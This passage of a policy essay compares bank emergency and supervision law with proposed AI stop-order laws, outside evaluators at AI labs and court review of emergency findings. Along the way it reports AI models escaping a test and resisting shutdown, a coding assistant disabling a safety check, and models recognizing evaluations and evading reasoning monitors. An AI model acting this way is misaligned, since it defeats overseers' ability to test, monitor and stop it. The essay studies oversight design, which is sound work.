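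Officials were able to close Silicon Valley Bank even though its capital figures had not revealed the problem. Low capital is only one of the grounds on which the FDIC can appoint itself receiver. Another is that the bank will probably be unable to meet its depositors' demands, and California closed Silicon Valley Bank for a similar reason. If officials could have acted only when capital fell below a threshold, they could not have closed the bank that Friday. A threshold that requires action therefore does limited harm when it measures the wrong thing, provided that officials can also act on other grounds.

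### Ten deaths or fifty

The AI bills set numerical thresholds for acting. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act covers unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The House text of the FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress uses nearly the same figures and would leave the decision to a federal judge, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The article calls the thresholds high and notes that the law would regulate Anthropic, which drafted it.

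The Kill Switch Act's figures refer to past harm and the FRONTIER Act's to expected harm, so the Kill Switch Act's lower figures do not necessarily allow earlier action.

| Trigger | Can it be true before any harm? | Who could establish it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 deaths or $100 million of damage has occurred | No | Medical examiners, insurers and investigators, possibly weeks later |
| A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Yes | Evaluators can test what the model can do; officials must estimate how likely and how large the harm is |
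| The model has resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions from a monitor or escaped control | Yes | Usually the developer, from its own records |
| "Serious and immediate danger" | Yes | Whichever official the law names, with no set measure |

When a law defines an emergency by predicted harm, a numerical threshold is less exact than it looks, because it sets the size of the harm but not its probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another has an even chance of causing an accident that kills 40 and injures nobody else. The second model has the higher expected death toll, 20 compared with 10, but it can never meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The first meets the size requirement, but it qualifies only if a 1 in 1,000 chance is "material," a word the bill does not define. Under the Kill Switch Act's clause on deaths, officials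 could not act against either model until at least ten people had died.

The word "imminent" may restrain officials less than it appears to. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present now, but the harm could be years away. The two acts also define damage differently. The Kill Switch Act counts all economic damage, while the FRONTIER Act counts only damage to or loss of property. A cyberattack that closed several ports for a week could cost $2 billion in lost business without clearly destroying $1 billion of property.

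Some of the Kill Switch Act's triggers require no harm. They are easier to establish than a prediction, but trivial events can meet them. For example, a coding assistant that switched off a safety check without permission to finish a task could count as a loss of control. In such cases, the bill relies on its requirement that any order be proportionate. Rep. Lieu's office described the bill as reaching systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, but the text requires an incident to have already occurred.

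Open standards have supporters in AI policy too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm." Senators have discussed a standard based instead on the developer's conduct. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could check this before anything went wrong, but a developer's carefulness is an unreliable guide to whether its model is dangerous. The conduct standard therefore suits routine supervision better than an emergency.

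### No capital ratio for AI

A capital ratio of 4 percent means roughly the same thing at two different banks, because every bank divides dollars by dollars under the same rules. There is no agreed unit for what an AI model can do. Its score on a hacking test depends on the tasks chosen, the tools it may use, the time it gets and the skill of the person running the test. A high score is also not enough to predict how much harm would follow, because that depends on who has access to the model and how well the targets are defended.

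The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to set and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to have a third party assess the risk of exceeding them. Two companies could therefore set different thresholds. If the Commerce Secretary has published relevant test methods, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding required for a final order, but can issue a provisional order without applying them.

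The bill uses the computing power used to train a model, which can be measured, to decide which developers to cover. But computing power doesn't measure what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so the threshold may need to fall. The bill requires officials to consider efficiency but only allows them to raise the threshold. By contrast, in 1991 Congress let bank regulators adjust most of the capital levels in either direction.

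### Combining an event with a judgment

A better trigger would require both an event that officials can verify and a judgment about the danger. The FRONTIER Act already has most of the events, in its definition of a "critical safety incident," but uses them only to require reports. An AI law could let officials issue an order when one of these events has occurred:

- Someone has stolen or altered the model's weights.
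- The model has escaped its developer's control or resisted a shutdown, including by breaking out of a test.
- An independent evaluator has confirmed that the model gives help with a weapon that people cannot get elsewhere.
- Someone has used the model in an attack that killed people or disrupted critical infrastructure.

Officials would also have to find that leaving the model in use creates a serious and immediate danger, and that the order would reduce it. The systemic risk exception similarly requires that the FDIC's action "avoid or mitigate" the harm. Requiring a listed event would prevent officials from acting on a general worry, and requiring this finding would prevent them from shutting down a widely used model over a trivial event. Officials would not have to wait for deaths, since theft, escape and an evaluator's finding can all come before any injury.

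On the public evidence, the order against Fable 5 would have failed this test, because other models gave the same help when Anthropic tested them, so removing one would have reduced the danger very little. The government would have had to state any evidence to the contrary. The July escape of OpenAI's models would have met the first part of the test. The second part would have depended on whether the models were still running outside the company's control or could escape again.

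Any list of emergencies will eventually miss something, so the law should also allow orders for comparable unlisted events. To keep officials from using this provision routinely, Congress could require more sign-offs for these orders and make them expire sooner. There is a precedent in Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which requires the Federal Reserve to make additional findings when fewer than five governors approve a loan.

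Numerical thresholds would then be useful for forcing officials to decide, as in the 1991 law. For example, if a model had caused ten deaths, the responsible official could have 24 hours to issue an order or explain to Congress in writing why none was needed.

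## Continuous supervision and the evidence for a fast decision

A clear trigger is of little use unless officials can quickly find out whether the facts satisfy it. In March 2023, officials could collect withdrawal figures over a weekend because examiners were already supervising the banks involved. Yet those supervisors had known about serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank for more than a year without getting the bank to fix them. AI developers began giving outside evaluators comparable access only in 2026, and on terms that the developers largely set.

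### What officials know about a bank in advance

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank about once a year, or every 18 months for many small ones. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) explains that examiners instead work on large banks all year, sometimes from an office inside the bank. Under a system known as CAMELS, examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and also give it an overall rating. The ratings are confidential because a bad one could start a run.

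| Source | How current | Use in drafting a certification | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examiners assigned to the bank | Same day | Withdrawals, cash and collateral available | They depend on the bank's own figures |
| Standard filings | Quarterly | Show which other banks have similar assets and depositors | Can be months old |
| Confidential ratings | About yearly | Show which banks to call first | Slow to change |
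| Stress tests | Yearly for the largest banks | Estimate the losses that banks could absorb | Cover only the scenarios that officials chose |
| Resolution plans | Every two or three years | Identify operations a receiver must keep running, and possible buyers | The bank writes the plan in calm conditions |

These sources are useful for different parts of the legal test. To find that a least-cost resolution would have "serious adverse effects," officials need to know which banks resemble the failing one and whether money is leaving them. The filings help officials identify similar banks, and the examiners help them detect withdrawals. To find that the FDIC's action would help, officials need to know what the FDIC could do with the failing bank, which is the subject of a resolution plan.

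A bank can also weaken its own warnings. Silicon Valley Bank failed its internal tests of whether it had enough cash for a crisis. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of its April 2023 review of the bank's collapse, the bank responded to problems with its cash and its interest-rate risk by changing the assumptions behind its measurements.

### Thirty-one open findings

When examiners find a serious problem, they issue a finding that tells the bank to fix it. If the bank does not, they can move to an informal enforcement action, such as a signed agreement, and then to a formal order. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, and the Federal Reserve's review shows how slowly supervisors moved beyond them:

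| Date | What supervisors did |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 to 2022 | Noted weaknesses in managing interest-rate risk at three yearly examinations, without issuing a finding |
| Late 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity; considered rating governance "deficient" but decided they lacked enough support |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3 |
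| November 2022 | Issued the first finding on interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | Sent senior officials a memo on the bank's exposure to a recession |
| March 10, 2023 | The bank failed, with an enforcement agreement still in draft and a further downgrade unfinished |

The December memo contained much of what officials needed to know three months later. It reported that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that the bank had large unrealized losses on the securities it would have to sell if withdrawals continued. The team treated this evidence as a reason to keep monitoring the bank.

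The bank's earlier rating contributed to the delay. A new team took over supervision in 2021 because the bank had grown past $100 billion in assets, and the team hesitated to call the bank's governance deficient a few months after its predecessors had rated the bank satisfactory. Staff also told the reviewers that policymakers had come to expect more proof before supervisors criticized a bank. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervision had been "too deliberative." Staffing was another problem, since the Fed's supervisory workforce shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reported that the FDIC blamed staff shortages for its own slow response at Signature Bank.

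Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that the examiners were assertive enough but focused on internal processes rather than the risks that caused the bank to fail. The list of findings partly supports this, since 13 of the 31 concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But six concerned liquidity, including the bank's plan for raising cash in an emergency. Examiners had criticized that plan in November 2021, and the bank had only partly fixed it by the time of its failure. Better priorities alone would not have been enough, because supervisors were also slow to act on a problem they had correctly identified.

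### Examiners and their managers

Even a correct finding may not reach the officials who need it. GAO interviewed examiners of four banks that the FDIC supervised. Examiners of two of the banks said their managers had changed or deleted important findings without consulting them. One lead examiner learned of the deletions only when the final report went to the bank. At another bank, managers had added a violation that no evidence in the examiners' papers supported.

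The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) hold meetings where examiners, managers and specialists discuss findings before anyone changes them. OCC examiners must also record why a proposed finding was left out. The FDIC required no such meetings for large banks. It also didn't require the case managers who oversee those banks to switch banks after five years, although the other two agencies require this for similar jobs. Some examiners described biased behavior by case managers, including possibly inappropriate informal meetings with banks. The FDIC rejected GAO's recommendation to rotate case managers, and GAO later repeated it, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

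Four banks are too few to show how common the problem was. But a Treasury Secretary who receives a board's recommendation sees a conclusion that has passed through several layers of management. Requiring the recommendation to include the examiners' own assessment, with any disagreement, would take little time and would show whether anyone had removed or exaggerated a warning.

The public can rarely check any of this. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its review explains that the Fed normally keeps supervisory records confidential and released these because the case was exceptional.

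### A higher bar for examiners since 2025

The Federal Reserve has since made it harder for examiners to criticize a bank. In November 2025 it published principles that direct them toward "material financial risks" (Federal Reserve, 2025). Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said the aim was to sharpen supervision, not to narrow it. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), issued to staff in April, requires a finding based on a threat to a bank's soundness to show a significant probability of significant financial harm, unless the harm has already happened. An enforcement action requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm," defined as substantially higher. Examiners should generally accept the word of a bank's internal auditors that it has fixed a problem. Banks are encouraged to report supervisors who do not follow the principles.

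Silicon Valley Bank is a useful test of these rules. Guynn and Williams say that a loss is clearly significant if it would leave a bank less than well capitalized with its assets counted at market value. Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses would easily have met that standard, so examiners would have had firm grounds for a finding on interest-rate risk in 2022. The August 2022 downgrade would have been harder to justify. Only the management rating had fallen to 3. The other five ratings were at 2, including liquidity, which supervisors had also lowered, from 1, and the principles forbid giving management more weight than the rest.

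The principles also discourage "horizontal" reviews, in which examiners study the same issue at several large banks. A senior official must now decide that the benefits of each review outweigh its costs. Supervisors learn from these reviews which banks share a weakness, and officials need that information when they fear contagion.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) concludes that the changes favor banks on balance. American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight* reports that some critics worry risks could build up under less active oversight. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve announced that it would organize supervision into five regions, each under one leader, and that it planned to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major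 overhaul of its bank supervision*). A similar increase in 2018, from $50 billion to $100 billion, delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

Some changes go the other way. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* page describes a March 2026 proposal that would make certain large banks count unrealized gains and losses on available-for-sale securities in their capital. This would close only part of the accounting gap that made Silicon Valley Bank look healthy, because most of that bank's unrealized losses were on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, which the proposal does not cover.

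### Evaluators inside AI companies

In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested a form of supervision at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The assessment covered one month.

Anthropic went further on October 15, announcing that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to resident bank examiners and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and is in early discussions with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

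The first report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot judge whether it supports the conclusions.

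METR did disagree with its host, Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes older terms, under which METR saw only the company's internal report and Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether. Anthropic did not use that right.

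OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), says each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay.

State laws impose some duties regardless of a developer's consent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois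 has passed a similar law and will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### What an official could learn in 24 hours

Suppose a federal official hears on a Friday evening that a model may be dangerous. Some questions would be much easier to answer than others:

| Question | Answer by Saturday evening? |
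| --- | --- |
| What safeguards does the developer say it has? | Yes, from its published framework and reports |
| Has an outsider assessed the model? | Often, at Anthropic or OpenAI |
| Can other released models do the same thing? | Probably, if government testers can repeat the demonstration |
| What did the outside evaluator see? | Only the published part, unless the developer cooperates |
| Has another developer had the same problem? | Only if someone has reported it |
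| How does the model behave when it does not suspect a test? | Not reliably |

The third question would have mattered most in June 2026, and government testers could have answered it for Fable 5 without access to Anthropic's offices.

For an unreleased model, the official would depend on people inside the company. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved know about such models, which they discuss by codename. An official who called METR might reach someone who knew nothing about the case, and the researchers who did know would probably need the developer's permission to talk. Bank examiners work for the government and have no such conflict. The FRONTIER Act would require its licensed inspectors to report imminent dangers within 72 hours, but that is too long for a decision that officials must make in a day.

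An evaluator's report on an AI model also needs interpretation, because there is no common unit like a bank's capital ratio. METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine the redacted evidence.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluators learn about a model mainly by testing it, which works poorly if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, found more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). The model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling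 what their reasoning shows when asked to.

If a model behaves safely in all 100 independent trials, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it misbehaves less than about 3 percent of the time. But if the model recognized 80 of those trials as tests and would have behaved safely in them regardless, only 20 were informative, and the upper limit rises to about 14 percent. In practice the problem is worse, because the tester does not know how many trials the model recognized.

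A bad result is much less affected, because a model that writes a working cyberattack during a test can write one, whatever it believed about the situation. The evidence for issuing a stop order can therefore be stronger than the evidence for lifting it. Records of what a model did in ordinary use would help with both decisions, just as officials learn more about a run from withdrawals than from a stress test. But developers hold those records, and a model that can deceive a tester may also hide its actions from a monitor.

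### Mehta's proposal for watching the whole sector

METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has the job of combining reports from all developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for this, modeled on Basel III, the international bank rules written after the 2008 crisis. The system would cover models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than their public ones and face less regulation.

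Company staff, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a group of specialists with a prepared plan, such as cutting a model off from a network. It would also look for patterns that no single company could see, such as a jailbreak that works on two companies' models within the same reporting period. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot in which the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receives reports and the department's AI testing center evaluates them.

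To decide how strict the controls on a model should be, Mehta proposes a measure of the damage it could do if it went wrong, called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of users and systems it could affect, scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 is the reach of the most widely deployed model.

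Mehta's example is a company's internal research assistant, used by about 400 employees. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The assistant has many tools but cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. It can write to a system that feeds the company's products, which raises its reach to 0.15. Its ECAR is therefore 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Those values give an ECAR of about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the example's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest controls.

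Mehta uses the higher figure, so secrecy puts the company at a disadvantage. If fuller disclosure lowered the upper limits to 0.75 and 0.18, the result would be 4.05 × 10²⁵ and the model would fall below the strictest tier.

A second measure counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
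| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The example sets a minimum of 1,000 hours, so the model's testing is 412 hours short. Six evaluators with full independence and full access, each working 40 hours a week, could make up the difference in less than two weeks. A third score, for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, is also too low. The company would have to limit the model's network access, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and keep it from gaining more users or tools.

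Mehta would also create a tier of "systemically important AI institutions" for developers whose failure or compromise would seriously affect the rest of the AI industry because of their models' abilities, their computing power or how many others depend on them. Requirements would grow with the company's footprint, whatever the score of any one model. The closest existing rule is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But that rule applies to models rather than companies, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high capability alone should not qualify a model as a systemic risk, since one with near-perfect safeguards might pose none.

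Almost none of Mehta's numbers are based on measurement yet. He describes the thresholds as illustrative and the access weights as placeholders, and nobody has agreed on a method for scoring autonomy or reach. Companies would also have reason to choose flattering values, as banks did when they calculated their own risk weights. He proposes a standard scoring table that any trained evaluator would apply the same way, backed by outside audits.

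Even if the scoring works, a model's autonomy score falls when a competitor releases a more autonomous model, because autonomy is scored relative to the most advanced system. If that halved the assistant's autonomy score, its ECAR would halve too, although it had become no safer. Reach can also change suddenly. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July 2026 would have had a very low reach score until they escaped. Mehta would set a minimum reach score for highly capable models and recalculate when their access changes, but nobody knows the right minimum either.

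He acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet to audit, or of market prices that reveal growing doubts about a company. He also acknowledges that his ratios could give false assurance. The clearinghouse depends much less on those ratios. Officials deciding whether to stop a model could use a report that the same jailbreak had worked at two companies, even if nobody had calculated either model's ECAR.

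## How courts review emergency findings

If somebody sues over an emergency order, the judge reviews the evidence that officials gathered before issuing it. In the main financial cases, plaintiffs challenged the reasons officials gave or the terms they imposed, and no court ruled that there was no emergency. In 2026 two courts reviewed the Pentagon's finding that Anthropic was a risk to national security and reached opposite results.

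### MetLife's designation

The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important in December 2014, and MetLife sued in federal court in Washington. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) that the council had not properly shown that the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability.

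She objected mainly that the council had ignored its own guidance. In 2012 it had promised to examine a firm's borrowing, short-term funding and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the firm was to distress. With MetLife it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences. It identified banks and investors with money at stake but did not estimate their losses or explain how those losses would damage the economy. Menon says the council confused "exposure" with "vulnerability." The council could have changed its method openly and given reasons, but it denied having changed anything.

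The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 ruling in which the Supreme Court faulted a regulator for ignoring costs. She reasoned that unless the council considered the cost to MetLife, it could not know whether designation would do more good than harm.

Judge Collyer rescinded the designation, which had been in force for 15 months. The council later dropped its appeal, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. The council had spent 17 months on the last stage of its review, so she could fairly expect a forecast of losses. A court would find it harder to demand one after a weekend rescue. In its March 2023 memo, the FDIC predicted a wave of bank failures without saying how many, which might not have met Collyer's standard.

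### AIG's shares and Silicon Valley Bank's parent

The long lawsuit over AIG's rescue concerned the 79.9 percent stake in the company that the government took in return. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, argued that Section 13(3) did not allow the government to take the stake, and sought tens of billions of dollars.

In *Starr International v. United States*, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government, agreed with Starr in June 2015 that the Federal Reserve could charge AIG interest on its loan but could not take ownership of the company. But he awarded no money, reasoning that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless, so the shareholders were no worse off with a fifth of a company that survived.

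In May 2017 an appeals court, the Federal Circuit, threw out Wheeler's finding. It held that any claim over the new shares belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue, so Starr had no right to bring it. The court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve could take the shares. Accounts often confuse the stages of the case. Menon attributes the finding that the Federal Reserve lacked authority to a 2012 ruling, but in 2012 the court had only let the suit go ahead.

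SVB Financial Group, the former parent of Silicon Valley Bank, had about $1.9 billion on deposit there. On March 12, 2023, officials announced that all depositors would have access to their money, but within days the FDIC blocked the parent's accounts, reasoning that it might have claims against the company over the bank's failure. The parent, by then in bankruptcy, sued the FDIC as both insurer and receiver over the deposits. It relied on Janet Yellen's systemic-risk finding rather than disputing it, arguing that a promise to all depositors covered the parent too.

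These plaintiffs had little reason to deny that there was an emergency, because they wanted better terms from the rescue. People who think a rescue was unjustified usually cannot sue, because they have to show that it injured them personally. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, objects that the 2023 guarantee went against Congress's intent in capping deposit insurance, but that kind of objection gives nobody the right to sue. An order to stop an AI model would be much easier to challenge, because it would harm its target immediately and the target would have a strong reason to deny the danger.

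### Whether there was an emergency at all

Judges have mostly refused to hear that argument. In *Partisan Emergencies*, Glass (2025) finds that courts readily decide whether officials exceeded their powers but avoid deciding whether an emergency exists or whether officials used it as a pretext.

His main example is the national emergency that President Trump declared in 2019 to pay for a border wall after Congress refused the money. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define "national emergency." In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Trump* (2020), a federal court in Washington dismissed the claim that none existed, calling it "a quintessential political question," meaning one for the elected branches. The court noted that no judge had reviewed the merits of a declaration under the act, and it could find no standard in the statute for doing so.

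A court that declines to define an emergency can still judge whether an expense was foreseen. A federal court in California considered that question in a similar suit by 16 states. The Pentagon could move money to the wall only for "unforeseen" military requirements, and the administration had been requesting the money since at least early 2018. The court thought the states had a strong argument on this point, but it denied them an injunction because they had not shown that they would suffer harm without one.

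Courts have also been more willing to ask whether an emergency has ended. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), a landlord challenged rent controls that Congress had imposed on Washington because of a wartime housing shortage. The Supreme Court held that a law resting on an emergency can lapse when the emergency ends, and sent the case back for evidence on the housing market. Judges can handle this question more easily because by then there is a record to examine and less danger in taking time.

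But it can come too late to matter. Glass notes that when President Biden ended the border emergency in 2021, the Pentagon had already spent billions of dollars and signed contracts that outlasted the declaration.

### Loper Bright and the tariff ruling

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*. Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, which matters most for stretched readings like the FDIC's "other action" theory of 2008. The ruling changes less for the triggers, because the Court accepted that Congress may give an official discretion. In that case, judges check that the official stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons. A phrase like "serious adverse effects" probably gives the Treasury Secretary such discretion.

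The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle because it requires clear permission from Congress before an agency uses a power of vast economic or political significance. During the pandemic, the Supreme Court applied it to a national ban on evictions and to a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested. The justices blocked both measures without denying that COVID-19 was an emergency. They had let the eviction ban continue for a time, and Glass sees a pattern of deference up to a point, followed by strict review.

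In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court took the same approach to a presidential emergency. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court held 6–3 that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. It did not examine whether the emergencies were real. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected the argument that emergency statutes should be exempt from it. The other three relied on ordinary statutory interpretation.

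Officials therefore run the greatest legal risk when they use an old statute for a new purpose. Protecting a failed bank's depositors is less risky, because Congress wrote the systemic risk exception for that. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was more open to legal challenge, since it depended on treating use of a model over the internet as an export.

### Saffarini and Menon

Contributors to the Virginia Law Review's online edition have debated whether stronger review is a good thing. In *Judicial Review of Emergency Powers in Banking and Financial Regulation* (2025), Saffarini argues that since 2008 regulators have invoked emergency powers routinely, or when no real emergency existed, and that this adds to moral hazard. Saffarini would leave regulators some discretion, but thinks a credible threat of losing in court would make them save these powers for genuine crises.

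Menon replies that judges work too slowly and know too little about markets to supervise a panic. He worries more that officials may choose a weaker measure with a firmer legal basis, or wait, because they take the blame for the turmoil if a court unwinds a rescue they ordered. He cites Desirée LeClercq's research on rules issued during the pandemic, which found that courts struck down many of them and that agencies replaced fewer as time went on. The pandemic was also easing, so fear of the courts may not be the whole explanation.

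Menon's best argument is that under the major questions doctrine, courts consider how large a measure is, not whether the emergency is real. They would be more suspicious of a $500 billion guarantee in a real panic than of a $5 billion rescue that nobody needed. If so, the doctrine would do little to discourage small false alarms and could obstruct the response to a large crisis.

The cases give Saffarini some support. Collyer held the council accountable for poor reasoning, and it has designated no firm since. But nobody knows whether the council has become suitably careful or has missed a firm it should have designated, and changes of administration also affected its willingness to designate firms. *Starr* is a weak deterrent because the government paid nothing and the adverse finding did not survive. More importantly for Saffarini's argument, courts can do little to punish false alarms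 while they refuse to examine whether an alarm was false.

Menon's prediction of paralysis has not come true in finance either. *MetLife* and *Starr* did not stop the Federal Reserve from opening six programs in March 2020, or stop three institutions from acting in a weekend in 2023. Both responses came before *Loper Bright*, though, so officials have yet to face a financial panic under the stricter rules. Menon's preference for clear statutes has better support, since the California court could use the word "unforeseen" to review a finding, but the Washington court could not use "emergency" that way.

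### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Judges may disagree even when the conditions are clear, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth signed formal findings that the company was a "supply chain risk."

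Hegseth made two findings under separate statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The Northern District of California issued its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit issued *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on September 25.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | Section 4713, on federal information technology |
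| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Evidence the court stressed | Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it | Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped some government tasks |
| Notice | Should have come first, since nothing was urgent | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon reacted to a refused contract term |
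| Result | Designation unlawful; permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The statutes' wording explains part of the split. Judge Rita Lin, in California, read "adversary" to mean someone who might secretly sabotage a system, which excludes a supplier that argues openly over a contract. Under the other statute, "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product can be a risk, which is a much easier test to meet. But the wording cannot explain why the courts also disagreed about the Constitution on largely the same facts.

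Lin's review was more searching than any in the financial cases. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memo, although Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment. The day after Hegseth signed, Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The statute required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to discuss the alternatives in his notice to Congress. He asserted that no such measure was available, but nothing in the record discussed an alternative. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

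The D.C. Circuit's majority deferred more to the Pentagon than Lin did. It found "ample support" for the designation, citing a recent dispute over Claude's use in a military operation that had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as intended. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Lin accepted that she owed him deference, but still required some articulable basis for suspecting sabotage.

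Her approach is stronger on the evidence about deployed models, because the government stopped defending its claim that Anthropic could interfere with them during an operation. The majority's concern is harder to dismiss, because a military that depends on a supplier's model has reason to care what the supplier has trained it to refuse. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a security risk.

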